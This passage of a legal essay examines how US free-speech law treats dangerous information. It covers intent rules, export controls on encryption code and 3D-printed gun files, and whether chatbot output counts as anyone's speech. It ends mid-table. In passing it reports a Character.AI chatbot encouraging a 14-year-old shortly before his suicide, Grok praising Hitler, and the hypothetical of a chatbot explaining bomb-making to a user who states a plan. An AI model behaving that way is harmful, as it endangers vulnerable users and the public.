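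The speaker had to know about the group's designation or its terrorism, but didn't have to intend to further that terrorism. Three justices dissented and would have required more than knowledge, at least for teaching and advocacy of this kind. The majority stressed that the law covered only work done in coordination with a designated group or under its direction. Americans could still praise the group independently, and could presumably have published the same lessons in a book.

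Two decisions in 2023 dealt more directly with a defendant's state of mind. Billy Counterman had frightened a singer by sending her hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages. Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have seen the messages as threats, without having to prove that he knew this. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threats of violence. Otherwise people would avoid lawful speech for fear of being misunderstood. Justice Elena Kagan explained that incitement requires more than recklessness because laws against it come closer to punishing political dissent.

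In the other case, Helaman Hansen had charged hundreds of noncitizens for a worthless scheme that he claimed would make them citizens. The government convicted him under a law against encouraging or inducing people to live in the country illegally. Read literally, that law might cover a relative who urged someone to stay. In *United States v. Hansen* the Supreme Court upheld the law by reading it narrowly, as a ban on purposely soliciting or helping with specific acts that the speaker knows are illegal. The decision somewhat supports *Rice*, since the justices accepted that the First Amendment doesn't protect intentional help with a crime. It doesn't settle whether a publisher could be liable for knowingly helping without intending to.

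### Why intent counts for more than danger

Except in the hydrogen bomb case, these rules depend much more on what the speaker intended or knew than on how much damage the information could do. Danger still matters, because it gives Congress a reason to pass a law and because *Brandenburg* requires that a crime be likely. But a fact doesn't lose protection just because it could help kill thousands of people.

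Considering intent makes sense when the speakers are human. A teacher and an accomplice can supply the same page of chemistry, and a judge who looked only at the page would have to treat them alike. Considering intent lets the teacher go on teaching. Volokh, who thinks intent is a poor dividing line, points out that it did not help a judge in Warren's position, since *The Progressive* wanted a debate about secrecy and did not want to spread the bomb.

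A chatbot makes the problem much worse because it can give the teacher's explanation in one conversation while giving the accomplice's help in another, perhaps without anyone at the company intending or knowing about either.

| Rule | What the speaker must intend or know | The difficulty when a chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Reason to believe the data will injure the United States or help a foreign nation | The developer may not know that the model can produce the data |
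| *Brandenburg* | Intent to produce imminent crime | Nobody intended anything about this user |
| *Rice* and *Hansen* | Purpose of helping with a crime | The developer built the model for general use and may forbid criminal use |
| Section 842(p), second offence | Knowledge that the recipient plans a violent crime | The user may admit the plan, but perhaps only software processes the message |
| *Humanitarian Law Project* | Knowledge of the group's designation or terrorism | The user need not mention the group |
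| *Counterman* | Awareness of a substantial risk that the words will seem threatening | No human chose the words or saw them |

### A speaker without a mind

Suppose a man tells a chatbot he plans to bomb a building, and it explains how to make the bomb. A friend who gave the same answer would probably be guilty under section 842(p). The ban applies to "any person", which the Congressional Research Service reads as including companies, but American law doesn't treat software as a person. The law usually attributes to a company what its employees learn and intend at work, so if no employee saw the conversation, the company may not have the knowledge the crime requires. The man is guilty if he goes ahead with the bombing, and perhaps earlier, but possibly no one is guilty of helping him.

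The developer does know generally that some users will ask such questions. According to Volokh, criminal law often treats such general knowledge as knowledge. Somebody who blows up an occupied building knowingly kills the people inside, even without knowing their names. But as with the alcohol manufacturer in the college town, the law doesn't hold a company that sells video recorders responsible for buyers who copy films illegally. Like video recorders, chatbots have many legitimate uses.

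Tone would accept the gap in most cases, since no developer can follow every conversation. Tone also relies on a Supreme Court case in which the families of people killed in a terrorist attack argued that Twitter had aided the terrorists who used its site. The justices rejected the claim because it rested mainly on Twitter's failure to act. Tone concedes that a stranger who coaches someone through a specific robbery is doing more than sharing information, and that lawyers now describe some chatbots in the same way. Repeated warnings to a developer would make the harm easier to foresee, but in Tone's view they still wouldn't prove that the developer intended it.

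The comparison with Twitter is imperfect because Twitter's users wrote the posts, whereas a developer's own model writes the instructions. Courts may therefore find it harder to describe the developer's conduct as a mere failure to act.

Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argues that speech that is unprotected when a person produces it, such as bribery, extortion and criminal solicitation, is also unprotected when an AI produces it. He thinks someone who asks a chatbot for a libel about a neighbour and then posts it should face the usual legal tests of what he knew. He also thinks the government might be able to require developers to stop their models from spreading unprotected speech, although a law that said only that would probably be too vague. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, similarly treats incitement and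 threats from chatbots as unprotected, but acknowledges that courts may have to work out who the speaker is and whether that person is at fault, at least in defamation cases.

This approach works well for the libel, because a person publishes it. It works less well for crimes that the law defines partly by intent. A sentence urging a riot is incitement only if somebody means it to cause one, so a model's unprompted sentence might never qualify. Sunstein says it isn't clear what it would mean for an AI to produce unprotected speech on its own.

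A court could also rely on what the company learns from monitoring, since many developers scan conversations for signs of misuse. But a rule based on knowledge gives companies a reason not to monitor. American courts partly deal with this by treating people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it. That would cover a company that switched off its monitoring to stay ignorant, but probably not one that had too many conversations to read.

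In principle, civil lawsuits offer a way around the intent requirement. In *Rice*, the Fourth Circuit repeated Judge Learned Hand's old distinction that a criminal accomplice must want the crime to happen, while for civil liability it can be enough that the crime was the natural consequence of what the defendant did. A family suing a developer would much prefer the civil test, because it doesn't require anybody to have had a guilty mind. But the court suspected that the First Amendment might demand more than this test does. If it does, and if a chatbot's answers count as speech, families would again have to prove an intent that nobody had.

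The remaining option is to regulate a few subjects by their content, as the Atomic Energy Act does. A rule against models explaining how to build a nuclear weapon wouldn't need to mention intent. It would also cover a chatbot that combines scattered public facts into a correct design, which is much what Morland did. The closest precedent is Warren's order, which was temporary and which no higher court endorsed. It also applied to one article that a judge could read before deciding, whereas a rule for chatbots would have to cover answers that no one has written yet.

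## What happened when export controls were applied to software?

The Atomic Energy Act is unusual among American laws in restricting information by its subject, but export controls do so too, and for a far longer list of subjects. A company needs a licence to send certain goods abroad. The controls also cover information about how to make those goods, because a foreign buyer who had it could make them himself.

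Two U.S. departments run the main export control systems. The State Department controls weapons and other military items, which it lists on the U.S. Munitions List. Its rules also cover *technical data*, which includes information required to design, produce, operate or repair a listed weapon. The Commerce Department controls dual-use goods, such as advanced machine tools. Its rules also cover *technology*, which is roughly the information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. In both systems a drawing needs a licence because of the object it describes, whether an engineer posts it, emails it or reads it out over the telephone.

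Sharing information can also count as an export even if the information never leaves the country. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled drawings to a colleague who is an Indian citizen without permanent residence, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a *deemed export*.

Both systems exempt information that is already public. Anyone may send a library book abroad, whatever it explains, and scientists may generally share basic research that they intend to publish. These exemptions remove most of the conflict with free speech, but they don't settle whether someone needs permission to publish information for the first time. That question became pressing in the 1990s, when a web page posted in Ohio could immediately reach readers in India. Programmers were the first to take the question to court.

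### A book and a disk

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies eavesdrop on foreign governments and terrorists and didn't want them to have good encryption, so the State Department put encryption software on the Munitions List.

In February 1994 the programmer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that included pages of *source code*, the text of a program as programmers write it. The department answered that the book was in the public domain. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same source code, and the department later decided that the disk was a munition.

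Karn sued. The government's lawyers argued that a disk gave foreigners an easier and more reliable way to encrypt messages than a printed page. Karn answered that he had tested the printed code against the disk and that they did exactly the same job. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the lawsuit a needless use of the courts and ruled for the government. He assumed that the First Amendment covered the code, but found that the government was restricting the disk because it made encryption easier, not because of any idea it expressed. In 1997, after responsibility for civilian encryption had moved to the Commerce Department, an appeals court sent the case back without ruling on his reasoning.

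The distinction between book and disk had some practical basis. Typing out a long program without a mistake takes patience, and a control can do some good by discouraging impatient people. But the distinction made sense only as long as typing was a nuisance. The Commerce Department recognized this, and when it took over the controls, it reserved the right to restrict printed code that a machine could easily scan.

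### A licence to publish

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein invented an encryption method that he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in two short programs, and in English instructions that translated the programs almost word for word. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish any of these, and it said he needed one for all three.

Bernstein won in the trial court. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel wrote in 1997 that exempting print while controlling electronic publication "makes little or no sense", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States*. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and lost by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999).

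The majority concluded that source code was expression, at least as cryptographers used it. A computer can't run source code directly. A program called a compiler must first translate it into *object code*, the instructions that the machine follows. Source code is meant for people to read, and cryptographers had testified that they used it to state their ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs.

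The government replied that source code, unlike a recipe, could control a computer without telling its user anything, and that the licence rules applied only to this function. The judges rejected the argument that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" removed First Amendment protection. They pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech. Many people now program computers by describing what they want in ordinary English, so the example is now much less hypothetical.

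The licence requirement wasn't illegal just because the code counted as expression. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, since they could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. It also relied on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a Baltimore cinema, had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, although Maryland admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the censorship system lacked three safeguards, which the encryption rules also lacked.

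| Safeguard required by *Freedman* | What the encryption rules provided |
|---|---|
| The censor must decide within a short, fixed period | Officials had 90 days, but could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline |
| A court must be able to review the decision quickly | No court could review the final decision |
| The censor must go to court and prove that the restriction is justified | The applicant had to persuade officials |

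The government could have provided these safeguards and still required licences for encryption software if it had set firm deadlines, narrowed the grounds for refusal and taken disputed cases to a judge. The safeguards don't apply to every licence. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) the Supreme Court held that a city didn't need them for content-neutral park permits. A government defending an export licence will therefore argue, as the US government did against Karn, that it is regulating what code does and is neutral about what it expresses. The Ninth Circuit left open whether the encryption rules were neutral.

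Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He compared source code to the parts of a machine and thought that most people who obtained it wanted to keep their messages secret, not discuss cryptography. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him, but not that they should be struck down for everyone. Patel had considered the exemption for print a sign that the rules were irrational, but Nelson took it as evidence that the government did not want to suppress ideas.

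The court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the majority's opinion, but the rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the government settled with Bernstein, while a later appeals court describes the rehearing as withdrawn because the dispute had become moot. Either way, the opinion is not binding. Campaigners still often cite the case for the slogan "code is speech", but the judges wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and they expressed no view on object code. Rozenshtein thinks the case shows only that something can be speech even though it is code.

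### When the code does something

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The government let him export his printed textbook but not the programs. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that most people who received such code would value it for what it could do.

The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate. The *Bernstein* majority had relied on evidence about how cryptographers used code, but the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It said judges should apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on code, and should consider the code's power to run a computer when deciding whether the government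 has justified them. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how a government can pass that test. Film studios had encrypted their DVDs to prevent copying. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that unlocked them, and the studios sued under a federal copyright law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the First Amendment covered both the source code and the object code, since programmers could learn from either. But it upheld an order forbidding Corley to post them, because the law applied to the program's ability to unlock DVDs and not to the information it conveyed.

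The court treated a programmer's communication with another programmer as speech in the constitutional sense, but never instructions to a computer. Communication with an ordinary user may be speech, depending on how much the user has to think, and clicking a button is not enough. The court took this approach from its earlier case, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), about software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. It had denied that software protection because its designers meant customers to obey it mechanically.

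Courts would probably treat the program that opens an electronic lock as they treated Corley's. A locksmith who can read the code learns how the lock's flaw works, so the First Amendment would apply, but a state could still forbid people to distribute the program because it opens doors.

### Printing a gun

Cody Wilson's Texas company, Defense Distributed, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. The company began posting files online at the end of 2012. The State Department warned it that this disclosed technical data to foreigners and was therefore an export, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). The department advised the company to take the files down and ask for an official ruling. The company asked, then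 waited about two years for an answer, which came in 2015, a month after it had sued. *Freedman* was supposed to prevent this kind of delay.

The government called the files "the functional equivalent" of weapons, because anyone with the right printer could use them to produce a working gun. It worried about assassins carrying plastic guns past metal detectors and embargoed countries printing spare parts. Judge Robert Pitman refused to suspend the rules. According to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, he treated the files as speech but thought the rules were neutral and passed intermediate scrutiny.

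The company appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, and lost again in 2016. The court held only that Pitman had been entitled to refuse a temporary order, as the National Law Review's *State Department Scores Victory in 3D-Printed Guns First Amendment Battle* (2016) explains. The court didn't decide whether gun files are speech, though people sometimes cite the decision as a ruling that they aren't. The judges thought a wrongful ban would harm the company temporarily, while publication could harm national security permanently. Judge Warren had compared the two possible mistakes in much the same way when he stopped the hydrogen bomb article.

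Judge Edith Jones dissented. The Export Law Blog summarises her view as being that exporting means sending things across a border for money, so giving away files on an American website doesn't qualify. That reading would also cast doubt on deemed exports, which cross no border. The Fifth Circuit (2017) voted nine to five in March against rehearing the case. Judge Jennifer Elrod, one of the five, complained that the court had treated "national security" as a magic spell.

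The government then settled a case it had been winning. In April 2018 it was still telling Pitman that the case concerned its power to keep weapons from terrorists. Later that month it reached a tentative settlement, and in July it approved the files for unlimited release. Three days later, eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and eleven more states joined them. Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the approval and in November 2019 cancelled it, because the State Department had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice and had not explained why it abandoned its own recent findings that the files endangered world peace. He did not rule on free speech. Defense Distributed said it had posted the files as soon as it received the approval.

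In 2020 the government moved most civilian guns to the Commerce Department's list, where published information is normally exempt from export controls. The exemption does not cover files posted online that a machine can use directly to produce a gun, or its frame or receiver. This rule roughly matches the distinction judges had been looking for between a file's *expressive* use, conveying ideas to a person, and its *functional* use, making a machine do something.

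New Jersey went further than the export rules. A 2018 state law makes it a crime to give a file that can program a 3D printer to make a gun to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and turns away those covered by the ban, and it is also challenging the law in court. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, dismissed the challenge in February 2026, in an opinion reproduced in Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time to File a Petition* (2026).

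Judge Cheryl Krause held that the First Amendment covers some code, but not purely functional code that has no expressive purpose or use. Anyone claiming protection has to show which kind of code is involved. She said judges should consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what it communicates, if anything.

The company's complaint listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, artistic and political value, but it didn't explain what each file contained or how a printer used it. The trial judge had invited the company to add those details, and it had declined. So the newest appeals court ruling doesn't decide whether gun files are speech either.

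### Kerr's padlock

Krause relied on an argument that the law professor Orin Kerr made against *Junger* in 2000. An inventor who wants to explain a new padlock could describe it in writing, but the best method is to hand one over and let the other person take it apart. If code is speech because it is an excellent way to convey ideas about code, then the padlock is speech as well. Kerr added that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to show someone how to rob a bank. On this reasoning everything would be expression, and the First Amendment would no longer distinguish speech from conduct.

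The objection works against *Junger*, which covered source code because programmers *can* communicate with it. It is weaker against the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, which relied on evidence that cryptographers did publish and criticise each other's code, whereas few people use padlocks to exchange ideas. Krause also rejected the comparison with musical scores, because a score has no purely functional use, but code can make something happen without expressing anything. She pointed out that if code were treated like a score, laws against distributing computer viruses would look suspect.

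The best reply accepts that function matters but disputes when judges should consider it. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to review the company's case, argues that a judge should first accept that code which informs people is speech, and then consider its function when deciding how far the government may restrict it. Courts already treat threats and incitement this way, since both have practical effects but judges still ask when the government may punish them. The government could still restrict harmful code under this approach. Corley lost even though the court agreed that his code was speech, and a ban on viruses should be easy to justify.

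The reply doesn't fully answer Kerr, since a judge still needs some reason to exclude padlocks. Evidence of how people use the thing would supply one. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who must produce that evidence. Krause's rule puts the burden on the publisher at the start of a lawsuit. The petition objects that this could require an expert to explain an unfamiliar technology before anyone has gathered evidence. But a publisher usually knows what is in its own files, and Defense Distributed turned down a chance to say what was in its files.

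The order of the questions matters most when the government requires a licence. If the First Amendment doesn't cover code, none of the *Freedman* safeguards apply, and officials may take two years to answer a letter. Officials may still be able to refuse a licence for code that is covered, but a judge can ask them for reasons. For that reason, it seems better to apply free speech law to code that many people use to communicate, even if the government then wins most cases about dangerous programs.

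A federal judge in Florida adopted Krause's test within two weeks. According to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), New Jersey at first chose not to answer the petition, but the Court asked for a response in September and the state filed one on 25 November. At the start of December the justices hadn't yet decided whether to take the case.

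### A flu paper in the Netherlands

Export law can also apply to an ordinary scientific paper. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. An American advisory board first recommended that journals leave out the details, then in March 2012 supported publishing a revised version.

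By then the Dutch government had told Fouchier he needed an export licence to send the manuscript to the American journal *Science*. European Union rules, like American ones, control technology connected with certain dangerous viruses. Fouchier at first said he would ignore the demand, but he applied under protest and received the licence in April. The paper appeared in June.

Erasmus challenged the government's licence requirement in court. The European rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. In 2013 a Dutch court held that neither exemption applied and that Fouchier had needed the licence. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the question remains open.

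The public domain exemption did little for Fouchier because the government regarded sending the manuscript to a journal as the export, and the manuscript would enter the public domain only when the journal printed it. American courts might well have called the licence a prior restraint. The distinction between expressive and functional code would also have favoured Fouchier, since the manuscript was prose that no machine could run. Yet a paper about a flu virus might contribute to far more deaths than a file for a single-shot pistol, so whether a machine can run a piece of information is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

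### Why encryption controls loosened

In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export most retail encryption products after a single technical review. It also let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government. Lighter controls remain today, but most people who publish encryption software barely notice them.

Bernstein's victory in the Ninth Circuit probably explains why the government treated published source code so generously, but it doesn't explain the rest of the change. Bernstein had won on source code, whereas the new rules also freed finished products. Supporters of "code is speech" tend to credit the courts, and the timing gives them some support, because the White House announced the change in September 1999, four months after the ruling. But Bernstein's was the only appellate win before the new rules, since Karn had lost and the *Junger*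 ruling came three months after they did.

Trade explains more of why the government loosened its controls on encryption. American companies were selling software with weakened encryption abroad while foreign competitors sold strong encryption, and online shopping couldn't grow without secure payments. The industry lobbied Congress for years, and the government had started to loosen the controls in 1996 by moving civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies may have been unhappier than they admitted. The Ninth Circuit quoted a National Research Council report in which vendors said they had a considerable incentive to keep quiet, because they were at the mercy of the officials who granted licences.

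Copies made the controls less useful. PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, soon spread abroad. Supporters later printed its source code as a book, exported the book legally and scanned it in Europe, relying on the same distinction that Karn had challenged. The government's lawyers argued in Karn's case that unlimited exports of ready-made software would be a far greater threat than some source code on the internet. They were probably right, but this mattered less as foreign products improved.

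The gun files suggest that widespread copying alone doesn't make a government give up on controls. People downloaded the Liberator's design more than 100,000 times in two days in 2013, and the company now says its files have been downloaded millions of times. New Jersey is still defending its ban 13 years later, and no large industry is asking it to stop.

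## Is what a model generates anyone's speech?

In each of the code cases, a person wrote the disputed file. Bernstein wrote Snuffle, and people designed the printable pistols. No person wrote a chatbot's answer, though it looks much more like ordinary speech than a computer program does.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why bread costs so much, and it answers, like the newspaper in Mill's example, that corn dealers are starving the poor. If a columnist had written that sentence, the First Amendment would protect it almost completely. Whether it protects the chatbot's answer depends on whose freedom a ban would restrict. Lawyers have considered four possibilities: the model, the company that developed it, the user who asked, and the people who read the answer.

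### A death in Florida

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was one of the first cases to raise the question. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters. One of them imitated Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in the television series *Game of Thrones*. It encouraged him to come home, and according to *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025), he killed himself moments after telling it that he would "come home right now".

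His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which she said had helped develop the service. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case in January 2025. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes two of its arguments. Courts had for decades thrown out lawsuits that blamed media companies for suicides and killings, and the company argued that this one should be thrown out too. It also argued that a victory for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive what the chatbots produced.

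Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case on 21 May 2025. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the type of model behind most chatbots. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, she explained that the company had to show how chatbots resemble other media that the First Amendment protects, not just point out that they do. She thought it had not shown this.

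Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to hold that chatbot output was speech "at this stage", as WUFT (2025) reported, though news reports sometimes describe this as a ruling that it isn't speech. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and hasn't yet seen any evidence. Conway also agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", which is hard to reconcile with doubting that the output was speech. Legal Newsline reported that she dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress. The negligence and product liability claims went ahead, and they raise separate questions about who should pay.

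Defendants in federal court can't automatically appeal a refusal to dismiss. The free-speech group FIRE supported an early appeal, arguing in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway had taken an "unduly narrow and dismissive approach". The parties settled in January 2026. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* points out that *Garcia* left open whether the First Amendment protects what chatbots generate, which may be the ultimate issue in such lawsuits because protection would defeat most of them.

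### The model

In 2023 the journalist Benjamin Wittes wrote in *Lawfare* that people had created "the first machines with First Amendment rights", though he asked readers not to take this literally. He meant that ChatGPT's output is obviously expressive, so courts following existing doctrine would treat it as speech regardless of what produced it. If he is right, a law that restricts answers by subject, such as a ban on chatbots blaming corn dealers, would normally face strict scrutiny.

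A few scholars have considered whether an AI could itself have free speech rights. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued in 2016 that nothing in existing law rules out such rights for a sufficiently complex AI. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that today's chatbots don't have them, because American courts currently extend free speech rights only to people inside the United States and to citizens abroad. That rule excludes foreigners abroad as well as chatbots.

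Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, add that free speech law assumes a speaker whom other people can persuade, shame or jail. A model is a poor candidate for that speaker, but this doesn't settle whether its output is anyone's speech. A printing press isn't a person either, and banning presses would still restrict the people who own them, use them and read what they print.

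### The developer

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told a Colorado federal court in 2026 that every choice in building its chatbot Grok is an expressive act and that Grok's answers are protected speech. The fullest argument for this view comes from Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. Barthold points out that a developer selects the training data, decides what the model should aim for and sets limits on what it may discuss. On a panel organised by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Barthold added that developers decide whether a chatbot has a sense of humour, and how firmly it contradicts users who are wrong. A newspaper editor also writes few of the articles but decides what kind of paper it is.

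Barthold relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a platform is expressing itself when it chooses posts according to its own standards. The majority did not decide whether the same is true when an algorithm responds only to what users seem to like.

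Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the majority, also asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts those are. Conway relied on this passage in *Garcia*. FIRE and Barthold both think that was a mistake, and the passage is weak authority, since Barrett wrote only for herself and didn't answer the question.

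Salib thinks the developer isn't speaking when a model generates text. A video game designer can build a game to tell a particular story, but a chatbot's developer wants it to be able to say almost anything, including things that nobody at the company has thought of or would agree with. If a user asks for the chatbot's favourite number, the reply will probably not be the favourite number of anyone who built it. Salib compares developers to parents, who shape a child for years but aren't speaking whenever the child does. A developer who wanted to express an exact opinion through the model would also often fail, because people don't write a model's weights line by line and can't reliably predict its answer to a new question.

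Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy base a general test on this difficulty. In Branum's summary, they argue that machine output lacks "speech certainty" because no human speaker knows the content of the output when the model generates it. A columnist who attacks corn dealers knows what her column says when she publishes it, but a chatbot's developer will probably never see the chatbot's answer.

One objection is that people often speak without planning every word. A radio host who takes live calls doesn't know what the callers will say. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a parade who had let in many groups with no common message. It said that requiring one clear message would leave Jackson Pollock's paintings unprotected. But Pollock saw each painting before he sold it, and the organisers knew which groups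 were marching. The parade and the paintings show that a speaker doesn't need a precise message, but they do less to show that someone can speak by releasing words that nobody has seen.

David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argued in 2025 that the models' output isn't speech because the models lack communicative intent. American courts do ask about intent when they decide whether conduct, such as burning a flag, counts as expression, but they don't usually ask about it when somebody restricts written words. If a censor removed an anonymous pamphlet from a library, nobody would have to prove what its author meant in order to challenge the removal. The chatbot's sentence is also in English, and a reader will understand it as a claim about corn dealers.

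On the panel, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took the middle position that some of a developer's choices are expressive but many are not. That seems right. If a company trains its model to defend free trade whenever someone asks about food prices, a law against those answers restricts the company from expressing its opinion. If the company never considered the subject and the model learned its answers about corn dealers from old newspapers, the company has a much weaker claim that those answers are its speech. The drawback is that a judge would have to determine how each kind of answer came about.

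A California social media case points in the same direction. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block a state law restricting personalised feeds for minors. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, the judge regarded such feeds as a "mirror" of users' interests and not as the platform's speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objected that a platform would then have free speech rights when it blocks a post but not when it recommends one. If other judges accept the comparison, they will be less likely to treat a chatbot's output as its developer's speech when it agrees with whatever the user believes than when it follows the developer's detailed instructions about politics.

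A developer's claim that a model's output is the developer's own speech is weakest for the most dangerous answers. Developers try to stop their models from explaining how to make weapons, so when a model explains it anyway, the developer can hardly say that the explanation expresses the developer's views.

Stanger and Schneier also object that companies claim a model's output as their own speech when a government wants to regulate it, but disown it when it causes harm. After Grok praised Hitler in 2025, xAI blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model. A company can hold both positions without contradicting itself, just as a newspaper can defend its right to publish and still deny that it was careless. But a company that wants an editor's rights over its chatbot's answers makes it easier to argue that it should also have an editor's responsibility for them.

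### The user

Sunstein thinks that when somebody uses AI to produce a text and the government forbids it, the government is regulating that person, even though a machine generated the words. A user who asks for an angry letter about corn dealers, changes a few sentences and sends it to a newspaper is clearly speaking.

Salib's reply concerns what happens before the user sends anything. People ask chatbots for a joke or an explanation because they want something they haven't thought of. If you ask a friend a question, your friend's answer isn't your speech, and Salib sees no reason why a chatbot's answer should be. This also seems right, but a person can still *adopt* the words by knowingly presenting them as their own. Stanger and Schneier would hold companies liable for a system's output unless a human adopts it.

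The user may have rights even before adopting any of a model's output, because people need tools to speak. Barthold argued on the panel that a state can't avoid the First Amendment by leaving a newspaper's articles alone and taxing its ink and paper. The Supreme Court struck down such a special tax in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Salib agrees that chatbots can be tools for speech, since people use them to edit drafts and find ideas. But he compares them with loudspeakers, which governments may regulate more freely than the speech that comes out of them.

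### The reader

In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. Corliss Lamont, an American pamphlet publisher, sued when the Post Office held back a copy of the *Peking Review*. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) because having to return the postcard burdened his own constitutional rights, regardless of whether the magazine's Chinese publisher had any.

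The best argument for applying the First Amendment to what chatbots generate rests on what lawyers call the *right to receive information*. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that developers might have rights in their programs' output, but that users' rights to listen and to speak are probably more important. Barthold also starts with the reader, pointing out that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, who died more than 2,000 years ago and never had First Amendment rights.

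A state might answer that people have a right only to the information that exists after it regulates chatbot companies. Barthold counters with *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Supreme Court objected that booksellers would then sell only the books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books as well. Tone has the same worry about developers who fear lawsuits.

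A serious objection to this argument is that, unlike a model's output, the *Peking Review* and Aristotle's works were written by people. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison argue that if a model's output isn't speech, its users can't have a free speech right to receive it. Being informative isn't enough. Kerr's padlock is informative too, but a law against selling defective padlocks doesn't violate a locksmith's freedom of speech.

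The chatbot's answer has a better claim to protection than the padlock, because people use it almost entirely by reading it. Similar evidence persuaded the *Bernstein* majority, and Judge Krause's test in the gun file case also gives weight to how people use a thing. It would be odd for a history of the corn trade to lose all protection because its author turned out to be a machine, when no reader had noticed any difference. But the Supreme Court has never applied the right to receive information to words without a human author, so a judge could follow Atkinson and his colleagues without contradicting any precedent.

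Even if readers have a right, it may be a weak one. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist in person, and the government refused him a visa. The Supreme Court accepted that the professors' First Amendment rights were involved, but let the refusal stand because the government had given a legitimate reason for it. Barthold concedes this case is "a wash". Salib thinks rules on what people may hear from speakers without rights get lighter review than rules on protected speakers. Readers usually win under *Lamont* and lose under *Kleindienst*. The government's control of the border probably explains much of the difference, and that reason applies less to chatbots because most chatbot companies are in the United States.

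### Ordering opinions and banning recipes

The choice among these theories matters in practice for two laws a state might pass, one requiring chatbots to tell people that corn dealers starve the poor and another forbidding them to explain how to make nerve gas.

| If courts hold that | Ordering the answer about corn dealers | Banning help with nerve gas |
|---|---|---|
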